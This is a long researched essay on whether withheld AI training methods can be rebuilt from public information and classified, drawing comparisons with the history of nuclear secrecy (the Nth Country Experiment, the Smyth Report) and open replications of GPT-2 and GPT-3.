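# Rebuilding withheld AI methods from public information, and whether such know-how can be classified

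## What AI companies withhold and how outsiders can learn it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to the models but keep much of how they made them secret. They withhold both files and the know-how to design a model, prepare its data and train it. Some people want governments to classify that know-how, as the United States does with the design of nuclear weapons. Whether such a rule could work depends heavily on how often, how fast and how completely outsiders rebuild withheld methods from public information.

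### How developers train a language model

Most of the know-how in dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its architecture specifies which numbers are combined with which, and in what order.

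Training sets the model's weights in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, mostly web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information, but it is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions.

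Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same prediction exercise on a much smaller collection of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever led to high scores. For mathematics and programming, the scoring can be automatic. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early version of its model R1 with a program that compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code to see whether it worked, so nobody had to write out worked solutions for the model to imitate. The program also gave a reward for the right format.

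R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An outsider who learns the recipe for this training still needs a decent base model to start from. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a rough threshold in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, saying that reinforcement learning can move the right answer to the top if it is already among the base model's fifteen most likely guesses.

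### What developers hold back

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware and amount of computation used, and how the dataset was built. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, as quoted in *OpenAI* (2024) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems.

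Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and computation were among the most opaque topics. The average fell partly because the team rewrote its criteria between the two editions, made several of them stricter and added companies that scored badly. But some companies also disclosed less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the most basic facts about a model, such as its size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

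A long document can reveal little about how a company prepares its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, but nearly all of them report test results and only a few paragraphs describe training. According to those paragraphs, the data consisted of "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", other datasets and text generated by other models, and Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which accompanies the model's release in the European Union, puts the quantity of text at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the highest of the form's three ranges, and the next covers 1 billion to 10 trillion. A rival learns only that the dataset is very large, which it would already have guessed.

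Most of the leading American developers also withhold the weights of their best models. Some companies publish theirs, but doing so does not disclose the training method. Anyone can download and run the weights of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, yet all three companies finished in the bottom half of the transparency index. The weights are the result of training, and outsiders can learn very little from them about which data the developer used or what it tried first and abandoned.

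The last item is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. It is an output of the finished system rather than part of the method, but developers have begun to hide it because competitors can train on it. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw text. The full text is sent in encrypted form, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the encryption is meant to prevent rivals from training on it.

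### What becomes public anyway

A company that sells a model has to let people use it, and users can test what it does well and badly, time its replies and compare prices. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI development, infers from running speed that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they derive from. Customers pay for Claude's hidden reasoning by the token, so they can tell its length from the bill without seeing the text. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can also estimate how much computation went into training, and those estimates have kept rising since the leading companies stopped publishing parameter counts.

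Companies also voluntarily publish research papers, system cards and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. How much they publish varies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google's report for Gemini 2.5 came late enough to draw questions from British lawmakers. Benchmark scores are plentiful, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the test. This complicates every comparison between an original and a copy, because the two scores may come from slightly different tests.

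Press reports and staff moves add fragments of information. Releasing a product also unavoidably shows that it can be built. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory succeeds, others stop wondering whether the goal is reachable and put serious effort into it.

### Four routes by which know-how spreads

Reconstruction means working out a withheld method from public information alone. This route matters most for any classification scheme because it requires no leak and no crime. Know-how and abilities also reach competitors by three other routes, which often make the evidence about reconstruction harder to interpret.

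One method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies abilities without revealing how the first developer produced them. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed a little over 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

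Employees also take what they know to new employers. In February 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching staff to obtain its trade secrets. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed the amended complaint too and did not let xAI amend it again. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

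AI companies' confidential information can also be stolen outright. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China.

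R1 is the best example of the confusion between rebuilding a secret method and extracting it from another company's models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, o1, and many people took it as proof that outsiders could rebuild a secret method quickly. NSA, CISA and FBI dispute this in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and its base model, V3. Anthropic argues more generally that observers mistake the results of extraction for innovation.

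DeepSeek denies it. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says the company did not include them on purpose. One of the paper's referees said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not be 100 per cent sure, and pointed to other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work.

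Both sides have an interest in their version, and the agencies' evidence is less clear than their conclusion. They list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 first appeared, so it could have contributed only to later versions. Even if the allegation is only partly true, it weakens DeepSeek's models as evidence that outsiders can rebuild withheld methods from public information. The same applies to any fast copy whose makers could have trained on the original's outputs. Cases in which the outsiders published their own data and code, or in which the original's outputs were not available to train on, are stronger evidence.

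### Four yardsticks

Four measurements make the cases comparable: lag, reproduction fidelity, cost, and whether the original maker ever confirmed that the outsiders had it right.

Lag is the time from the first public showing of a system to the first outside system that matches it on a stated measure. It is measured from the showing because outsiders can see that date, although the developer may have had the method for months before. Lag also includes training time. Epoch AI points out in an essay that a competitor who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to run the training, and uses three months as an illustrative figure.

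Reproduction fidelity is the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's on the same measure. The result can depend heavily on the measure, so a fidelity figure means little unless the measure is also given. For example, DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller models, and Epoch AI tabulates the scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest of these models scored 83.9 per cent and R1 scored 97.3, a fidelity of 86 per cent. On AIME, a harder American contest, the same small model scored 28.9 per cent and R1 scored 79.8, a fidelity of 36 per cent.

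Cost is the hardest of the four to establish. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million comes from its technical report on V3 and covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it also omits the true cost of distilled data. Even apart from that objection, leaving out experiments is a serious omission, because at MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, they still use much more computing power than final runs, according to Epoch AI. A fair cost estimate for a reconstruction would therefore include failed attempts.

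Companies rarely confirm that outsiders have correctly guessed a secret method, because doing so would reveal it. Their silence is therefore not evidence for or against a guess. Sometimes a company later publishes the method, and anyone can then compare the guess with it.

Without confirmation, outsiders can usually show only replication, meaning that their system matches the original's measured performance, whether or not by the same method. Many different recipes can lead to the same score. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. "Close" is generous on some benchmarks, such as AIME, where Stanford HAI's chart has OLMo 3 at 78.1 per cent and every other model above 91. Stanford HAI credits only careful pruning and selection of data, while Epoch AI mentions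 that the pipeline for OLMo 3 included distillation. Whichever account is right, nobody can tell from OLMo's scores how xAI trained Grok 4. A team can also have the correct method but fail to match the original because it lacks the computing power.

### Classification, and the difference between a file and an idea

In the United States, information ordinarily becomes classified when an official marks it as classified. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, provides three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and requires the official to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so it does not cover a training method that a company's engineers develop with the company's own money. Nuclear weapon design, by contrast,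 is "born secret" under US law, meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone creates it.

Even where classification applies, it suits some secrets, such as model weights, better than others. Weights are stored in a large file, which takes up two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. The owner can encrypt the file, limit who can access it and watch for large transfers. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among its safeguards. A rival also cannot work out the same weights independently, because two teams that follow the same training recipe from different random starting numbers end up with different weights.

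An idea has none of these properties. The core of R1's training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, can be stated in one line and is easy to remember. An engineer who knows it will still know it after changing jobs. Ding's thousands of pages gave a jury physical evidence to examine, but a second team that has the same idea independently takes nothing from the first and leaves no such evidence. Security measures at the first company do not affect the second team, so a government that wanted to keep the idea secret would have to forbid that team to publish its own work.

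## What nuclear history shows about rebuilding secret designs

Physicists faced the problem of the second team in 1939, before any government took an interest in it. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin had found that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power or destroy a city. Over the next three decades, Americans tried voluntary censorship, military secrecy and controlled disclosure. In 1964, a weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published literature.

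### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing before anyone knew whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode. In February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, but only to explain a cable that might follow. No cable came. In March Joliot's group published its finding that fission, the splitting of the nucleus, releases neutrons. At Columbia, Fermi's and Szilard's teams had independently made the same discovery and sent off their papers that month.

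Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists agreed, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Szilard's circle also approached the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Joliot refused. A press release about the Washington group's work had persuaded the French that the news was already out, and they also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and needed the credit to raise money. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists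 in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Weart found that only two laboratories, in Paris and at Columbia, were pursuing the same result, although both Fermi and the French had assumed that laboratories everywhere were. The field was therefore small enough for a secrecy pact, and this one nearly worked. But the two groups still reached the same answer in the same month, so secrecy at Columbia alone would have gained very little.

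A year later, with Europe at war, the same people succeeded. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors in February 1940. In May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent him a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay it. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not seen the connection with fission, and voluntary restraint does not stop scientists from publishing sensitive results they don't recognise as sensitive.

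The Berkeley letter drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and held back the rest, promising the authors that it would eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research. The government had no part in it, though an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves when Szilard raised secrecy with the official uranium committee in April.

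Breit had unusual advantages. Only a few laboratories and a handful of journals were involved, and German troops were overrunning France as he wrote his letters. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists, because they would be giving up the publications their careers depended on.

### The graphite measurement

The best-known success of this censorship concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard asked them to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard and the figure stayed unpublished. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured German graphite, got a much higher figure and concluded that carbon was unsuitable.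 The German programme turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, part of a history of American secrecy rules, also suggests that the German effort might have gone quite differently.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) draws a different account from the German wartime reports. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known theorist, had already predicted the same low figure for carbon that Fermi obtained, so the American result would have confirmed what he suspected. Fermi's measurement was faulty and probably came out so low by mistake. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned samples of their graphite within two weeks of each other to measure the impurities,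 and both were puzzled to find less than half of what they expected. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), the journal publisher's summary of the work, describes the two men's tests that month as "identically pessimistic".

The two countries differed in what they could buy. In the winter of 1941–42, American physicists learned of an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, from an oil company in Pennsylvania. The government then gave their order priority over everything else the largest manufacturer was making. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had identified the impurities in Bothe's graphite by April 1941. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged them but judged that making purer carbon was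 practically impossible.

On this account, withholding the figure may have made some difference, but not much. A manager at Siemens, which produced Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer material in 1940, and a published American result might have prompted the Germans to ask for it. But the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first large reactor experiment, so a small quantity would not have helped Germany much. Germany's own secrecy also hindered its programme. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's finding.

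### What Flerov inferred from the silence

Withholding papers can alert specialists to secret work, because they may notice that the papers have stopped. In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. His report in the *Physical Review* drew no comment, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site. In 1942, while in military service, he found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start one too, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

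The inference was sound, but its effect on events is doubtful. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had already reported on the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Stalin authorised new nuclear research in September 1942, and its director, Igor Kurchatov, had a clear picture of American progress from intelligence reports, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

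Flerov understood what the missing papers meant because he knew the field well enough to expect them. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any country's. Flerov noticed the gap even though Breit's committee had let some innocuous papers through. From it he learned that a secret existed and roughly what it was about, but nothing about how the Americans were proceeding.

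### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended any doubt that an atomic bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, testified that year that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". He thought the world's physicists learned more from this fact than they could have from anything else (quoted in Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee and made Soviet nuclear research a high-priority industrial effort.

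On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a technical history of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). A commercial edition followed in September. Its 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication, and the book was translated into Russian and several other languages, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

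The historian Alex Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, gives two reasons for this odd decision. The scientists who proposed the book wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves feared that, without a clear line between what was public and what was secret, the roughly half a million people who had worked on the project would give the secrets away a little at a time. The book set that line by letting them discuss what it contained and requiring them to keep the rest secret.

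The book therefore also indicates which secrets officials thought they could keep. Its security rules allowed information that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real bearing on making bombs. Basic physics passed easily while chemistry and engineering mostly did not, although Wellerstein thinks Smyth's interests as a physicist also partly explain the balance. Groves was content to reveal the general picture and guard the details. Critics at the time thought he had this backwards, since anyone who started with the general picture would discover the details along the way.

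One attempt to withdraw a published detail failed. The August printing had a sentence about an unexpected problem in the American reactors, and the September edition left it out. When the physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation in 1948, he found that it followed the September edition but included the missing sentence, which meant that someone in the Soviet Union had compared the two versions closely.

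The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). It had capable physicists and the Smyth Report, but it also had very good spies, so we can't infer from the four-year lag how long the physicists would have needed without them. The lag figure for DeepSeek's R1 has the same defect.

### The Nth Country Experiment

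The United States later ran an experiment in designing a nuclear weapon without help from spies. By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American weapons, set out to measure one part of that problem. According to the operating rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the aim was to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The yield, or size of the explosion, had to be "militarily significant", which the rules defined loosely as enough for a few such weapons to noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

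The laboratory chose physicists who had just earned their doctorates and were new to weapons work. David Dobson, from Berkeley, had done experimental atomic physics and had never taken a course in nuclear physics. David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois, had studied solids. Both began half-time in May 1964, and Pipkorn left the project in 1966 to join the laboratory's regular staff. Robert Selden, an army officer with a doctorate on liquid helium from the University of Wisconsin, joined full-time in March 1965. He had taken one semester of nuclear physics from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and spent part of one class reminiscing about it. Selden said the only thing he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one.

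The three designers could use any unclassified source they found, but they had to be able to identify each one. Any design they produced would be secret by law, whatever its sources, so they held security clearances and worked inside the laboratory's fence, among people who knew the answers. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) mentions "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as well-known security leaks. To prevent such leaks, the laboratory isolated the designers and required them to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing.

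Laboratory staff acted as the small nation's technical services. When the designers wanted an experiment or a calculation, they wrote down the problem and the result they needed, and senior staff replied using only techniques in the open literature. The designers received the results of computer calculations but never saw the programs. Staff also searched for publications on subjects the designers listed. The committee volunteered nothing. W. J. Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the exchanges, compared it to a New Englander who is asked by a tourist whether the road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

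The rules limited the exercise to work that physicists could do on paper, which left out most of what a real country would have to do. The designers did not have to produce the nuclear material, which is the main barrier in practice. They did not have to solve engineering or manufacturing problems either, because they were told to assume that any material could be made into any shape. The laboratory also ignored the political obstacles that treaties would create.

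Livermore had expected this to take a year. The designers chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and said afterwards they could have finished the easier one much sooner. They had a first complete design by December 1965. They then spent another year improving it, always believing they were a month or two from finishing, and submitted their full report in December 1966.

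The three designers spent about three person-years on the project, not counting the time of staff who answered their requests. According to the designers' 1967 account, writing the final report took half a person-year, but Frank told later audiences that the report and other documentation had taken almost half of the total effort. The design itself therefore took roughly one and a half to two and a half person-years.

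### The verdict and the missing pages

In April 1967 the laboratory calculated what would have happened if the design had been tested, and told the designers. The committee gave a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year briefing officials in Washington and at the weapons laboratories, in the style of a television news programme. Their audiences included the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department.

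The public has never seen the results. According to Burr, the Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995 but blacked out its main conclusions, most of the design and the whole bibliography. Every item in the bibliography was an unclassified publication, so officials evidently thought that a list of the useful ones was itself worth protecting.

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the design in the same report, but only fragments of their critique are public. They wrote that the laboratory's own calculations, which used programs the designers didn't have, disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. They said the designers had little firm information about one sensitive property of the device and gave no detailed reasons for a discrepancy. They concluded that confidence in the expected yield "is unwarranted". They also questioned the choice of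 the harder approach, because a small country's government might care more about quick results than about an appealing physics problem.

It is impossible to tell what the reviewers thought of the design as a whole, because the surviving sentences mostly concern how large the explosion would be and how well the designers could predict it. The same sentences could apply to a bomb that would work but be weaker than claimed, or to one that would hardly work at all.

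Journalists heard a more confident version. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank took the designers aside after their last presentation and told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) presented the experiment as showing that three young physicists with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb. "No nuclear knowledge" is an exaggeration, given Selden's course and what all three had learned in their training.

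In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) objected to readers taking the report to mean that essentially no secrets were left in bomb design. He pointed out that nothing in it implied that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. The only favourable verdict was a remark that Dobson remembered long afterwards, and its phrase "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" could cover a wide range of yields. Wellerstein's own hunch was that the yield would probably have been no more than a few kilotons, compared with about fifteen at Hiroshima. He argued that the public had no evidence that the design was a success, but did not claim that it was a failure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also called the outcome undetermined.

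New records have since weakened part of that objection. In January 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtains declassified documents, published two more items, the heavily blacked-out 1969 account of the briefings and a State Department notice inviting officials to one of them.

In his introduction, which is included in the 1969 account, Frank told audiences that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the designers had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Almost everything else was secret. Listeners' questions also survive, though most of the answers do not. One listener asked whether the laboratory had been surprised at "the successful outcome". The State Department notice, written by someone who had already attended a briefing, says that the physicists had achieved a workable design in about three years.

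The laboratory did call the experiment a success at the time, to cleared audiences that included fellow weapons designers at Los Alamos. This is much better evidence than a remark recalled after more than thirty years, but it is not a measurement. Nobody outside government knows what yield the laboratory calculated or what it counted as success. Frank had helped to run the experiment whose result he was announcing, and the State Department official was repeating what he had heard. The outsiders received confirmation from people who knew the secret, which is rare, but the reproduction fidelity, to use the term for AI replications, remains classified.

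### Whether there were "no secrets left"

If the design would have worked, the experiment shows that by the mid-1960s a small team could get from the open literature to a usable design on paper. It is weak evidence about what outsiders could have done in 1945, because the designers had nearly twenty years of publications that were not available to Los Alamos. They acknowledged that it helped to know a bomb was possible and to have a large postwar literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They also said that a 1960 study by the National Planning Association, a private research body, had already reached their own first level of understanding. Secrecy may once have delayed outsiders considerably, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

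Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly, looking for people who could work independently, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. Their ability limits the result less than it might seem to, because a government that wants a bomb will also pick good people, and in the 1960s many countries could find three of them.

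The designers may also have had information that was not public. They listed possible leaks inside the laboratory, including remarks by colleagues, a seminar notice sent out before it was declassified, which a secretary hurried to collect, and a strange paperweight on a desk down the hall. They thought it better not to ask what the paperweight was, and admitted they had speculated about it only because it was in a weapons laboratory. By their account, none of this helped much. They had one other advantage that was harder to remove: when they asked for an experiment, experts who knew how the real thing behaved gave them the answer. A real country would have had to do the experiment itself and might have botched it.

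The designers also faced handicaps that a real programme would have avoided. They worked mostly part-time and could not discuss their ideas with anyone outside the group. They lost time over the wording of requests, and early on they put off some questions for fear of looking foolish. These handicaps lengthened the three-year effort and the expert help shortened it, but nobody can say which had more effect.

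Wellerstein's most important point is that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their calculations against many test explosions. The Livermore team believed that its design was credible without a test, but it could not check and learned the answer only because the laboratory told it. A country working alone would have had to build the device to find out. Secrecy protects AI methods less in this respect, because a team that thinks it has worked out how a rival trained a model can train its own, run it on the same benchmark and compare the scores, if it can afford the computing power. Failed attempts cost money, but they also show the team what to try next.

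One prediction gives some independent sign of how much the designers had learned. In their December 1966 report, they judged from news accounts that China, which had first tested an atomic bomb in 1964, might test a thermonuclear weapon, a far more powerful type, within about a year. China did so in June 1967. However, the designers saw no way to design such a weapon themselves without testing.

### The Princeton term paper

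A better-known amateur design is much weaker evidence. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public documents to describe an atomic bomb in a term paper. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave it an A, and newspapers made Phillips briefly famous as a student who had designed a bomb.

Phillips's case seems to go further than Livermore's, since he was one student working for a few months without a laboratory's support. But his grade showed only that a distinguished physicist thought the paper was good coursework, and nobody built the device. According to Wellerstein, critics objected that neither Phillips nor another amateur designer, Dimitri Rotow, had good grounds for confidence that his bomb would work as intended. Wellerstein later raised the same objection to the Livermore design. Dobson and Selden at least had a weapons laboratory run the calculations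 and report a result, while Phillips had only a professor's grade and press attention. His paper is evidence that a student could assemble a plausible description of a bomb from public sources, but whether that bomb would have worked was never established.

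## Open replications of withheld models, from GPT-2 to AlphaFold 3

Unlike Phillips's bomb, copied AI models have test scores. Between 2019 and 2024, outsiders set out to copy four well-known systems whose developers had withheld the weights, the code or both. These were OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, which Google's subsidiary DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. The developers published very different amounts about their methods, so the cases give some idea of how much information a capable outsider needs.

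### GPT-2: two student copies

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the weights, dataset and training code because people might use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and an outline of the data, which came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results. The company hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, keeping to its schedule even though others had released larger models by then.

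Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size by early June. He had never used this type of model or Google's specialised chips. Google let him use the chips for free through a research programme, and he trained the model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* estimates that he worked around 200 hours and spent €600 to €800. He had to guess how OpenAI had joined the training texts together, because its paper didn't explain this, and he was unsure how it had varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. He also used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because the usual one needed more memory than he had.

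Leahy first believed his copy matched GPT-2, but he had made several mistakes in measuring it, including letting training text leak into the test. OpenAI helped him measure it properly. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On three standard collections of text, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51. According to Leahy's *Addendum*, his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He thought it probably wrote worse than the smallest version OpenAI had already released, and he blamed differences in the training setup.

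He had promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. After discussing it with people who responded, he withheld it. By then he knew the copy was weak, but he thought someone might save computing power by building a better model from it, and that releasing it would undercut his case for caution.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, did publish their replication of GPT-2, in August 2019. They started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its training settings. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues value the computing, which Google again donated, at about $50,000 and report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

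The students had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and a sample that OpenAI published later showed that one guess was wrong. Documents in the sample were between 40 and 1,024 tokens long, whereas the students had discarded everything under 128 tokens and set no upper limit. Their copy was still close to the original. They also wrote to GPT-2's authors several times for details of the model and its evaluation, without success.

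Both student projects worked from the same incomplete paper and had free hardware. The Brown students, who succeeded, also had settings that a third group had already made work and published for Grover. The projects differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those settings, but it fits Leahy's own explanation of his failure. The details OpenAI left out mattered in June, but by August the Brown students didn't need them because they could use Grover's.

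Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large language models were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. OpenAI came to accept part of this argument. The smaller model and its description were already public, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's report on the release, said that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results.

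### GPT-3: a published recipe and an expensive machine

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Customers could pay to use it over the internet, but OpenAI did not release the weights. The paper was much more useful to imitators than GPT-2's because it gave the number and size of the layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights).

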